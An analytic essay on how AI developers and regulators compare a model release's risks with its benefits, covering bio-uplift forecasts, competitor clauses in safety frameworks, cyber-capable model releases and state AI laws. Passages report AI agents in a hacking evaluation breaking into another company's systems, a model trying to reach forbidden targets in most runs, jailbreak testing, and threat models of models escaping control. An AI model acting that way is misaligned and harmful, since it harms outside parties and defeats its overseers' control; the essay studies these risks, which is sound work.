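The average person's chance of causing an epidemic in a given year, among the 220 million people, rises from about 7 to about 45 in a trillion. Each person's risk remains tiny, but together the increases add 12,000 expected deaths a year. Righetti puts the cost at about $100 billion, twice the yearly benefit of the billion-user model. Eleven reviewers, six of them subject experts and five forecasters with strong records, gave a somewhat smaller increase, from 2,000 to 8,000 deaths.

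The laboratory trial does not quite rule out an effect as large as the one in this scenario. If the true success rate without AI is 6.6%, the top of the confidence interval corresponds to about 17% with AI, an increase of nearly 11 percentage points. The trial's best estimate of the effect is far smaller, and the comparison is rough because nobody in the trial tried to make influenza and most participants had not finished a degree.

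Forecasters have tried to estimate the total risk directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts and 22 skilled generalist forecasters. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but the institute found that o3 already had.

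The institute later surveyed 77 people, including 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, about the laboratory trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report that the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, this time for an outbreak that causes at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. By then, AI had passed the test that the earlier forecasters expected would raise the risk to 1.5%. The two groups and questions differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but people who predict that an AI capability would raise the risk to a given level may not keep that estimate once AI has the capability.

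After forecasters learned the trial's results, their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 kept it and nine raised it. Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters what they would predict if 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded in a future trial. The median answer was 0.7%. For an outbreak with 100,000 deaths, the difference between 0.2% and 0.7% is 500 expected deaths a year.

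Safeguards could remove much of such an increase. In the 2025 survey, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. The median estimate fell to 0.4% with protection against jailbreaks and a legal duty for DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. An AI company that counts the whole reduction in its own safety case would be relying on a law it cannot pass and on checks by other companies.

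## Marginal risk: comparing a release with what already exists

In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer subtracts the harm that novices would do without any AI assistant. That baseline changes if a similar assistant is already on the market. In the invented example, 10,000 attempts a year produced 0.1 successful attacks with no assistant, 0.2 with a safeguarded one and 2 with an unprotected one. If a rival already offers an unprotected assistant of equal ability, and every attacker uses it, there are already 2 successful attacks a year. Releasing a new assistant, with or without safeguards, leaves the number at 2, so its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what already exists, is zero.

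This argument is often sound. If people can get the same help from a library, a search engine or another model, withholding a model prevents little harm. A company also controls only its own releases, so it makes sense to ask what difference a release would make.

The argument became prominent in the 2024 debate over open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that critics should ask how much these models add to the risk from existing technology, such as web search. They found too little research to answer that question for most kinds of misuse.

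Some companies now use their competitors' models as the baseline. This baseline is less stable than web search, because those competitors may be doing the same.

### Clauses about competitors

Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the non-profit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that at least six of these organisations referred to marginal risk relative to competitors, some only implicitly. Microsoft considered what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models. Amazon compared its models with public research and existing tools, which might include other companies' models. The other four were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI (in its *Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

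| Framework | Comparison | What the company may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival's dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Lower the safeguards it requires | No meaningful increase in overall risk; public acknowledgement; safeguards still stronger than the rival's |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models with similar abilities and weaker security | Adjust its recommended security level | Its own model's abilities are not meaningfully different |
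| Meta, February 2025 | The world without this particular model | Treat the model as below its "critical" threshold | The threat could occur without the model |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival at or near a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Lower the safeguards it requires | Acknowledge the overall risk; press the US government to regulate |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Risks that other developers' systems pose anyway | Proceed although industry-wide risk is high | Extra analysis; approval by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the argument plays a major role |

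In May, OpenAI (2026) said its framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company announced plans to revise the framework.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits how far standards can fall. If every company followed that rule, the least protective one could never lower its safeguards, because no rival would have weaker ones. But a company without the rule can lower its safeguards to any level, and the others may then lower theirs to just above that level. Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, in which the least responsible company sets the standard for the industry.

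Anthropic's 2025 clause had a different weakness because it applied even when a rival was "on track to imminently pass" a threshold. Two companies preparing similar models could each have cited the other's plans as a reason to relax.

European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones. Under a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, a new system must be no more dangerous than the state of the art. The competitor clauses instead let a company compare itself with a rival that has weak safeguards. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to relax safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

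### When the total stays the same

Before lowering its safeguards on these grounds, a company must establish that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably. In May 2025 Anthropic could not be sure whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a danger threshold, and it knew far more about that model than about anyone else's. Rivals may also keep some safeguards secret. OpenAI requires itself to "rigorously confirm" the facts about a rival but does not explain how.

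Even with perfect information, the total risk from misuse stays the same only under certain conditions. Attackers have to know about the rival's model and be able to switch to it easily, and they must gain nothing from using the two models together. In the example above, suppose that only half of the attackers know about the unprotected assistant, and the rest would use the new one. The number of successful attacks each year would then be:

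| New assistant | Attackers who know of the rival | Other attackers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not released | 1 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| Released with safeguards | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Released without safeguards | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The safeguards now prevent an expected 0.9 attacks a year, or 9,000 deaths if each kills 10,000 people. A company that dropped them because "attackers can use the other model anyway" would be making a very serious mistake.

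The argument is weaker still for accidents, such as bad health advice or a harmful reply to someone who is suicidal. These harms grow with the number of people exposed, and bad advice from one company does not make bad advice from another any less harmful. If a company with 900 million weekly users relaxed its safeguards to match a rival with ten million, the number of people exposed to the lower standard could rise about ninetyfold.

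The risk of losing control of an AI system can also add up across companies. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of causing such an event, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might make each other more dangerous, for example by exchanging code. They conclude that the industry should not accept comparison with competitors as best practice without much more analysis and public discussion, but leave specific remedies to later briefs.

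### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic used to promise safeguards that would reduce its own models' absolute risk to an acceptable level, whatever other companies did. It changed this approach in February 2026, explaining in its policy that the overall risk of catastrophe depends on several developers. If one paused to improve safety while the others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

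Anthropic also gave practical reasons when it announced the change. It said that government action had been slow and that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that the highest level of security against theft was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and in October 2024 it broadened this clause about competitors. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had planned strong future safeguards that it could relax if competitors did not match them, but the 2026 version reversed this approach. Anthropic now keeps its existing safeguards and plans to adopt some of the stronger ones only if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead.

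Anthropic also uses comparisons with competitors to raise its standards. If it has clear evidence that it leads in developing a highly capable model, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction. If one competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it.

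When Anthropic relies on marginal risk to proceed despite high industry-wide risk, it must provide the fuller analysis of benefits and describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'. It must also explain how that comparison affected its assessment and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge significant absolute risk even when its own contribution is small. This matters because a reader who sees only the marginal figure cannot tell whether the total risk is tolerable.

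Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but came to see it more favourably. Under the old policy, a company that could not meet its own standards had to either pause or claim it was adding little risk, which gave it a reason to make that claim even when it was false. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the extra transparency.

### Two baselines

If a model adds little risk because rival models offer the same help, it usually adds little benefit for the same reason. A student who could have used another chatbot gains only the difference between the two, just as an attacker does. Comparing total benefits with marginal risks therefore uses a different baseline for each.

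Suppose that, in the billion-user example, a rival's model would have provided $45 of the $50 benefit to each user and caused 900 of the 1,000 deaths:

| | Yearly benefit | Yearly cost of deaths | Benefit for each $1 of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both absolute | $50 billion | $13 billion | $3.80 |
| Both marginal | $5 billion | $1.3 billion | $3.80 |
| Two baselines | $50 billion | $1.3 billion | $38 |

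The release passes under either method that uses the same baseline for benefits and harms, but using a different baseline for each makes it look ten times better than it is. Mixing baselines can also change the conclusion. If the rival had better safeguards and would have caused only 500 deaths, the new model would add $5 billion in benefits and $6.5 billion in harm. With mixed baselines, the company would still report $50 billion in benefits against $6.5 billion in harm.

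When similar models are already available, a release's marginal benefit and marginal risk need not shrink by the same proportion. An attacker may need only one unprotected model, so a second may add almost no danger while still lowering prices for everyone else. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, says that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. A new competitor can bring such benefits even if its model does nothing new. A company can therefore claim substantial benefits and little added risk without contradicting itself, but it has to measure both against what people would otherwise have used.

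Company policies do not always require this. Anthropic's instructions for the extra analysis allow for risks that rivals pose anyway, but the instructions on the benefits of continuing do not mention what rivals would provide. Anthropic did try to subtract the rest of the industry's contribution when it described the benefits of being at the frontier. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, the company might relax security because comparable public models had weaker security or because the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweighed the risks. If the company used both reasons for one release, it would have to count only benefits that existing open-weight models did not already provide.

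### Ten increases of 5%

Small marginal risks can add up to a large one. As a hypothetical example, suppose that AI misuse causes 100 expected deaths a year, and that ten new models each raise the total by 5% over the level at the time of release. The new total is

100 × 1.05^10 = 163

Suppose the existing risk is 100 expected deaths a year, and ten developers release models one after another, each raising the risk by 5%. Each developer can truthfully report an increase of only 5%, but together they raise the risk by 63%. The first release adds 5 expected deaths a year and the tenth adds nearly 8, because the baseline keeps rising. By the fifteenth release, the risk would have more than doubled. Williams and colleagues compare this to a frog that fails to notice the water heating up. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has warned of the same problem, which it calls "risk creep".

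Comparing each model with a fixed baseline shows how much risk has accumulated. In the example, risk after the tenth release would be 63% higher than at a fixed date before the first. The other nine developers caused most of that increase, so a reviewer needs to know both the total and the last developer's own contribution. OpenAI uses both kinds of baseline for different purposes. It judges whether a model is dangerous in biology partly by comparing it with the tools available in 2021, but it could classify a model as dangerous on that basis and still lower the model's safeguards because of what a rival has done since.

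The marginal risks of individual models can also add up to less than the risk the models create together. If five companies offer identical unprotected models, withdrawing any one of them changes nothing, because attackers can use the other four. Each model then has a marginal risk of zero, although the five together may cause many attacks. Similarly, if either of two models could make an attack possible, neither is "critical" under Meta's definition, read literally, because the attack could occur without it.

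Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine's owner could argue that protecting the worker at their mine would have made no difference. In some jurisdictions, courts would hold all the owners liable.

Someone outside the companies would have to track the overall risk, because a company cannot see all of its rivals' safeguards and saves money by concluding that they are weak. A regulator with access to every major developer's models could choose a fixed baseline, run the same tests on each release and keep a running estimate of the overall risk. The estimate would have to include open-weight models from developers outside the regulator's control. The regulator would also have to decide how much overall risk to allow, as the Concorde regulators did for a whole aircraft. Anthropic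 thinks third parties should decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. OpenAI has proposed a starting point for shared safety standards.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. Whether that counts as a reduction in risk depends on the baseline. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the model scores 80% on a hacking test, that it would have scored 90% with the material left in, and that Moonshot's previous model scored 30%:

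| Baseline | Change in hacking score (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| The same model with the material left in | 10 points lower |
| Moonshot's previous model | 50 points higher |

Both comparisons would be accurate. Removing the material would have made the new model's improvement in hacking a sixth smaller.

To estimate the marginal risk, we need a third comparison, with the models that attackers could already use. If another open-weight model already scored 80%, the release would add little to the hacking ability that anyone could download, but if the best of the others scored 50%, it would raise the top open-weight score by 30 points. Stronger closed models exist, but their developers can monitor users and ban accounts, which Moonshot can't do for copies that run on other people's computers.

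The same comparison applies to the benefits. If the model is valuable because no other open-weight model is as good, it may be more useful to attackers for the same reason. Removing dangerous material from training can reduce the help available to attackers while leaving most other abilities intact. It also keeps the baseline lower for later releases. In the illustration, the next company to publish a model that scores 80% could say that it adds no hacking ability to what is already available. If Moonshot had left the material in, a company could say the same of a model that scores 90%.

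Even real test scores would not show whether the release did more good than harm, because they measure each model's ability and not the number of attacks. But changing the baseline can turn an apparent reduction in risk into a large increase in ability, so a developer that reports the 10-point drop should also report the 50-point rise.

### Safer competitors and unilateral restraint

A new model can reduce total risk if it draws people away from a more dangerous one. Suppose a rival's model causes two serious accidents a year per million users and the new one causes one. If the new model has 100 million users and all of them switched from the rival, accidents fall from 200 to 100. But if half of them would otherwise have used no AI, the new model prevents 100 accidents and causes 100, so the total doesn't change. If fewer than half switched from the rival, the total rises. A company that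 makes this argument needs evidence of where its users come from. It also cannot assume that attackers will switch, since they have good reason to stay with the less protected model.

The case for unilateral restraint depends on how competitors respond. If they take over the market, holding back a model may only reduce the more careful company's influence. Williams and Freund agree with Anthropic that this is a real problem, but they think a pause would have credibly signalled serious danger and could have prompted others to act. A marginal-risk calculation that treats competitors' behaviour as fixed leaves out that possibility.

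OpenAI slowed its work in the summer of 2026 after a security incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and early evidence that OpenAI's upcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. For two weeks, it paused one stage of training on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring required about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored, and said that the stricter security had caused great cost and delay.

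OpenAI was trying to reduce the danger from its own models during training and testing. That danger exists whether or not other companies are careful, so this kind of restraint can be worthwhile even if no competitor follows. But this restraint is weaker evidence against Anthropic's argument, which is about pauses long enough for less careful companies to take the lead.

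## Releasing models that can hack: flaws found against attacks enabled

On 3 September 2026, a few weeks after its summer slowdown, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had faced a similar decision in April, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that protect important software. In June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public. All three models are good at finding software flaws, which defenders can repair and attackers can use to break in. A company could therefore count both the attacks a model prevents and the attacks it enables, but neither company did.

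### What the companies said

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the partners that received Mythos Preview were responsible for infrastructure "billions of people depend on", and early access was meant to give their defenders a head start. Willison reported in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The benefits were thus measured in people and flaws, but the danger that attackers would gain the same abilities was not quantified.

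When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that such models could do "profound good for the world" but that, without safeguards, people could misuse them to cause serious damage. Its evidence about the risk came from tests of individual requests and jailbreaks. In one partner's tests, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single requests about cyberattacks, even when the testers added any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. Outsiders competing for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different requests, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. These results are encouraging about the safeguards, but we can't tell from them how many attacks to expect from all of Fable 5's users.

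Anthropic also reported that the safeguards interrupt fewer than 5% of sessions. When a user makes a hacking request, for example, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Averaging over all sessions makes the inconvenience to users look small, though a security engineer may run into the safeguards every day while a novelist may never notice them.

OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026), published before Astra's launch, that the safeguards it had strengthened during the slowdown "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". In a set of hacking jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so failures fell from 41 to 8.5 per 100 requests.

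In Astra's system card, OpenAI assesses misuse "at the operation and campaign level", because an attacker can combine harmless-looking requests across many sessions and accounts. Its scenarios include disrupted power or water systems and an intrusion into financial systems that costs billions of dollars. A campaign is a better unit of harm than a request, but OpenAI did not publish an estimate of how much Astra raises the likelihood of a campaign. One of its tests reflects a campaign better than the refusal rate does. An automated attacker gets a fixed number of attempts, and the model passes only if it resists all of them.

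OpenAI reported the benefits to defenders as the share of tasks completed. With Daybreak Blue, a form of access for vetted defenders, Astra completed every test task that involved finding, analysing or repairing flaws.

| Release | Benefits to defenders | Risks from attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | Infrastructure for billions of people; thousands of flaws found | Described in words |
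| Fable 5 (June) | Good "for the world" | Results per test request and per hour of testing |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Share of defensive tasks completed | Campaigns described in words; share of test requests refused |

Only Anthropic's announcements resemble the usual mismatch, in which benefits are counted for the whole world and risks per test. OpenAI states its benefits in a smaller unit than its main risks. Neither company published enough to convert its figures into numbers of attacks, so matching the units can't show whether the two general releases were justified. The April restriction is easier to defend without a calculation, because it kept the model from nearly all attackers while still letting companies such as Apple, Amazon and Cisco use it.

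### Twice as many exploited flaws

By mid-November 2026, organisations had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic, a French technology site, reported this using figures from the security company VulnCheck, which attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

A steady percentage sounds reassuring, but it applies to a much larger total:

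1.4% × 50,000 = 700

1.4% × 100,000 = 1,400

The number of exploited flaws therefore roughly doubled. The 2026 figure may still rise, since the year was not over and attackers had not had much time to use the most recent discoveries.

The number of recorded flaws doubled, but software did not become twice as dangerous, because most flaws exist for some time before anyone records them. If a researcher finds a ten-year-old flaw, the total rises by one, but users are safer once they install the patch.

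The exploited flaws are more worrying. If AI had only helped find more flaws that nobody attacked, the exploited share would have fallen to about 0.7%. It didn't, so the extra discoveries alone cannot explain the figures. AI may have helped attackers find flaws or write the code to exploit them. Publishing more flaws may also have helped attackers exploit them before everyone had installed the fixes, and security companies may have become better at noticing attacks. The percentages cannot separate these causes or show how much any one company's model contributed.

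They also count exploited flaws rather than victims. Suppose attackers used 700 flaws against an average of 1,000 organisations each in one year, and 1,400 flaws against an average of 400 each in the next. The number of exploited flaws would double, but the number of attacks would fall from 700,000 to 560,000. If the average stayed at 1,000, attacks would double too.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the public catalogue of known flaws credited Anthropic with 442 entries, two of which attackers had exploited. At the general exploitation rate of 1.4%, we would expect about six. The difference could be chance, and many of the entries were new. The figure covers only flaws that Anthropic reported so that others could fix them. It would not include an attack in which a criminal used a Claude model to find a different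 flaw.

### From findings to fixes

Anthropic publishes a dashboard of the flaws its models find in open-source software, along with a ledger that lists individual findings. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
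| Repaired by maintainers | 629 |

A candidate is any crash or suspected flaw that a model reports before a person has checked it. Counting the first row as the benefit would be like counting a drug company's untested molecules as cures. The 33,000 serious flaws in Anthropic's Public Benefit Report are also a count of flaws found, not repaired.

The number of repaired flaws is disputed. VulnCheck counted 217 findings marked as fixed in the ledger, and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gave a further 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. The sum, 5,083, nearly matches the dashboard's total for reported flaws, so the ledger and the dashboard differ only in how many of those flaws they show as repaired. This may be because Anthropic withholds a finding's details from the ledger until a disclosure period ends, which would leave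 some repaired flaws listed there as only reported.

The trend also depends on the source. VulnCheck criticised Anthropic for adding only 15 fixes to the ledger since September. Garrity's earlier review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), noted that the dashboard listed 421 repairs. By the dashboard's count, maintainers had made 208 more since that review. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of VulnCheck's numbers with the dashboard, found the criticism partly justified and partly based on a misreading.

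It is fairer to compare the 629 repairs with the flaws that maintainers know about than with the nearly 38,000 candidates. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had repaired 97, or 6%, according to figures that a contributor copied to a mailing list run by Openwall (2026). By November, they had repaired 12% of the reported flaws. A month earlier, Anthropic had explained the backlog in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), saying that it did not have enough people to validate the findings.

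Some of the work of checking reports now falls on maintainers, many of them volunteers. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without an independent check. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from the new service did not describe vulnerabilities. Garrity also found that Claude rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as high or critical severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. A full account would subtract the time maintainers spend on weak reports from the benefit of the good ones.

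We can compare repairs with attacks by estimating how many of the repaired flaws attackers would have exploited. At the general rate of 1.4%, the 629 repairs would have prevented the exploitation of about nine flaws, and the 217 in the ledger about three. The true number could be much higher if Anthropic's models find unusually serious flaws, or if attackers will soon have AI that would find the same ones. It could be lower, because a repair protects users only after they install it. This estimate is still a more useful measure of the benefit than the number of candidates.

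The dashboard also omits most of what Glasswing's partners do with their own software. Davison (2026), in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, reported that about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by June. If they repaired 10,000, the same rough method would give 140 flaws that attackers could no longer exploit. Anthropic's evidence of what partners have completed consists mostly of examples. In its first progress update, Anthropic wrote that one Palo Alto Networks release had over five times as many patches as usual, and that Mythos Preview had helped a bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

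OpenAI's and Anthropic's counts of fixes are not directly comparable. OpenAI's Codex Security tool had scanned 30,000 codebases by June, and an automated process had judged more than 500,000 findings to be fixed, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* (2026). That is about 800 times the number of repairs on Anthropic's dashboard. But OpenAI's tool scans individual code changes, and its total depends on automated judgments, whereas Anthropic counts repairs to flaws it has reported to open-source projects.

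A repair can also be faulty. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious flaws under various conditions. Both models had a low rate of complete repairs. They often closed only some of the routes an attacker could use, and sometimes changed how the software behaved. Six difficult flaws are too few to give a general failure rate, but the results are a reason to check AI-written repairs before counting them as benefits.

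### What a head start is worth

Staged access means giving a model to some users before others, or giving some users abilities that others never receive. It changes the comparison because attackers and defenders no longer have the same exposure to the model:

net attacks prevented = (defenders with access × attacks each prevents) − (attackers with access × attacks each adds)

An open release gives more defenders and more attackers access to the model. A restricted release can include the defenders of widely used software and exclude most attackers, though some may still get in by taking over a trusted account.

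The value of a head start depends on how quickly defenders repair what they find. Suppose that a model can find 1,000 serious flaws, and that attackers with access to it exploit 5% of the unrepaired flaws each month. Over the ten months after general release, the cases of exploitation, counting a flaw once for each month in which attackers use it, would be:

| Repairs per month | No head start | Five-month head start |
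|---|---|---|
| 100 | 275 | 75 |
| 20 | 455 | 405 |

The head start prevents nearly three-quarters of the cases if repairs are fast, but about a tenth if they are slow, because 900 of the 1,000 flaws are then still open when attackers get the model. Finding flaws faster would not help when repairs are slow. As OpenAI wrote in June, defenders are now "overwhelmed with the number of vulnerabilities found".

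Defenders had nine weeks between the launch of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5. Six weeks in, open-source maintainers had repaired only the 97 flaws on the May dashboard, so the delay alone could not have made a general release safe. Anthropic relied on safeguards to keep the public from using Fable 5's hacking abilities, and offered Glasswing partners the same underlying model, named Mythos 5, without the hacking safeguards. Defenders therefore keep their head start for as long as the safeguards work.

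OpenAI's first stage was much shorter. It gave Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A few days are enough to repair some urgent flaws, but OpenAI relied mainly on giving different accounts different capabilities. On tasks that involved building a working attack to prove that a flaw was real, Astra completed 2.4% without Daybreak Blue and 92% with it. Vetted defenders can use that ability to decide which flaws to repair first, while an attacker with an ordinary account has to get past the safeguards.

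Restrictions also hurt defenders, because a small company or volunteer maintainer outside the programme may wait months for help that a large bank already has. To reduce this gap, OpenAI announced a commitment of $1 billion in subsidised access over six months, with local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers among those eligible. This is planned spending, so it counts as a benefit only once defenders have used the access to prevent attacks.

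If attackers already have an equally capable model, a restriction can even do harm by leaving defenders with weaker tools than their opponents.

Staging customers' access also does not address attacks that a model starts on its own. OpenAI built a test for this risk based on the Hugging Face incident, in which agents taking a hacking evaluation broke into another company's systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI later cautioned that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. For this risk, exposure is the number of runs in which a model could reach outside systems, and a company can accumulate many such runs before it releases anything.

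## Legal thresholds that count harm per incident

The Hugging Face incident resembles an event that California and New York both list as a possible AI catastrophe, a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight. But under both states' laws, such an event counts as catastrophic only if it does enormous damage in a single incident. Harm that builds up over many small incidents does not count, however large the total. The European Union sets no minimum size for the harm and considers whether it can spread widely.

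### California's definition

Under *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature's law on frontier AI, a risk is catastrophic if it is "foreseeable and material" and a frontier model would play a significant part in a very large loss "arising from a single incident". The loss must be more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

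- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition sets no maximum frequency, unlike HSE's limit on accidents with 50 or more deaths. It mainly determines what developers must assess and disclose. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model.

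The legislature also set a baseline by excluding from the definition the risk from information that people can already get in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A company can therefore subtract the help an attacker could get from a library or website, but not the help from a rival's chatbot. This stops the baseline from rising with each new model, at least for this kind of risk.

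### New York's change of unit

New York's RAISE Act now has the same definition, but the version that lawmakers passed in June 2025 did not. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) used the term "critical harm" and set a higher number of victims, without requiring a single incident:

| | New York, June 2025 | California, and New York now |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | 100 or more | More than 50 |
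| Damage | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Counted per | Not stated | Single incident |
| Can the risk alone make a release illegal? | Yes, if it is unreasonable | No |

Under the earlier wording, the state could have argued that 100 separate deaths from one model added up to a critical harm if they involved a listed type of weapon or a crime that the model committed without meaningful human intervention. Governor Kathy Hochul wanted a complete rewrite. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that the changes she agreed with legislators were largely meant to match California's language. She signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

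The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), repeats California's definition almost word for word. New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days.

### A thousand incidents with one death each

Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and causes 1,000 separate incidents in a year, each killing one person. The total is twenty times the 50 deaths in the definition, but no single incident comes close to that number. A different model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 60 people at once could meet the definition, if that chance counts as "material". Its expected number of deaths is 0.06, about 17,000 times smaller than the first model's total.

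The state would still hear about the 1,000 deaths. Both laws have a second category, the critical safety incident, with lower thresholds. It includes any loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, and any theft of a model's weights that does so. For some kinds of harm, then, one injured person is enough to require a report. Other kinds do not qualify at any size:

| Hypothetical case | Deaths | Meets the definition of catastrophic risk? | Must the developer report it? |
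|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives a terrorist expert help with one nerve-gas attack | 60 | Yes | Yes |
| An escaped model kills one person in each of 1,000 incidents | 1,000 | No | Yes |
| 1,000 people die separately after bad medical advice | 1,000 | No | No |
| A hospital follows bad medical advice and many patients die at once | 60 | No | No |

The list of causes excludes the deaths in the last two rows, however they are counted. Replacing "a single incident" with "a year" would bring in the escaped model but not the medical advice. Most cases of ChatGPT users in distress would also fall outside both laws, whether harm is counted per incident or per year.

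Neither law defines "incident", which matters most for theft. If a model working without supervision tricks a million people out of $2,000 each, the total loss is $2 billion. That is twice the threshold if the thefts count as one incident, but each theft on its own falls far below it. HSE prevented this kind of dispute by defining an industrial site. Under these laws, regulators or courts may have to decide what counts as one incident.

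### Who adds up the rest

Most state AI laws deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. ZwillGen (2025) mentions others on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. Older laws also apply, and *S. 8828* leaves existing rights and remedies in place. These laws count harm in different units:

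| Type of law | Example | Usual unit |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability | A family sues a chatbot company over a suicide | Claimant |
| Consumer protection | A state sues over false claims about a product's safety | Deceptive practice or violation |
| Health regulation | A regulator reviews an AI tool sold for diagnosis | Product |

Each row allows some aggregation. Courts can combine similar lawsuits, and a state's penalties can rise with the number of violations. But these totals cover only the cases that someone brings, and no agency is responsible for combining the rows into a yearly figure for one model.

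The two frontier laws do require yearly reports with aggregated information about critical safety incidents, from California's Office of Emergency Services starting in January 2027 and from New York's new AI office starting in January 2028. The New York office may also include anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so it could estimate more widespread harms. That would be ambitious for an office that made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Outsiders cannot easily make these estimates themselves, because the individual incident reports are exempt from both states' public records laws.

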